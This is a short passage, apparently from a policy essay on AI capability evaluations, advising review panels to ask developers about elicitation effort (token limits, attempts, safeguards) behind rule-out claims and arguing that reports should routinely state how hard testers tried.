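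Finally, the panel can ask the developer for the details, though most panels, unlike the EU's AI Office, can't demand them. If a panel has time to pursue only a few findings, it should start with rule-out claims that a decision depends on, especially those from long tasks with scores near the threshold. It could first ask how many tokens and attempts the model had, what share of the failed runs reached the limit, and whether safeguards were on. The developer's staff should be able to answer from their records within a day.

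Readers can currently tell little from a missing statement about how hard the testers tried, because almost everybody leaves these details out. If most reports included one, a developer with a thorough test would have good reason to describe it, and readers could reasonably take an omission as a sign of low effort.
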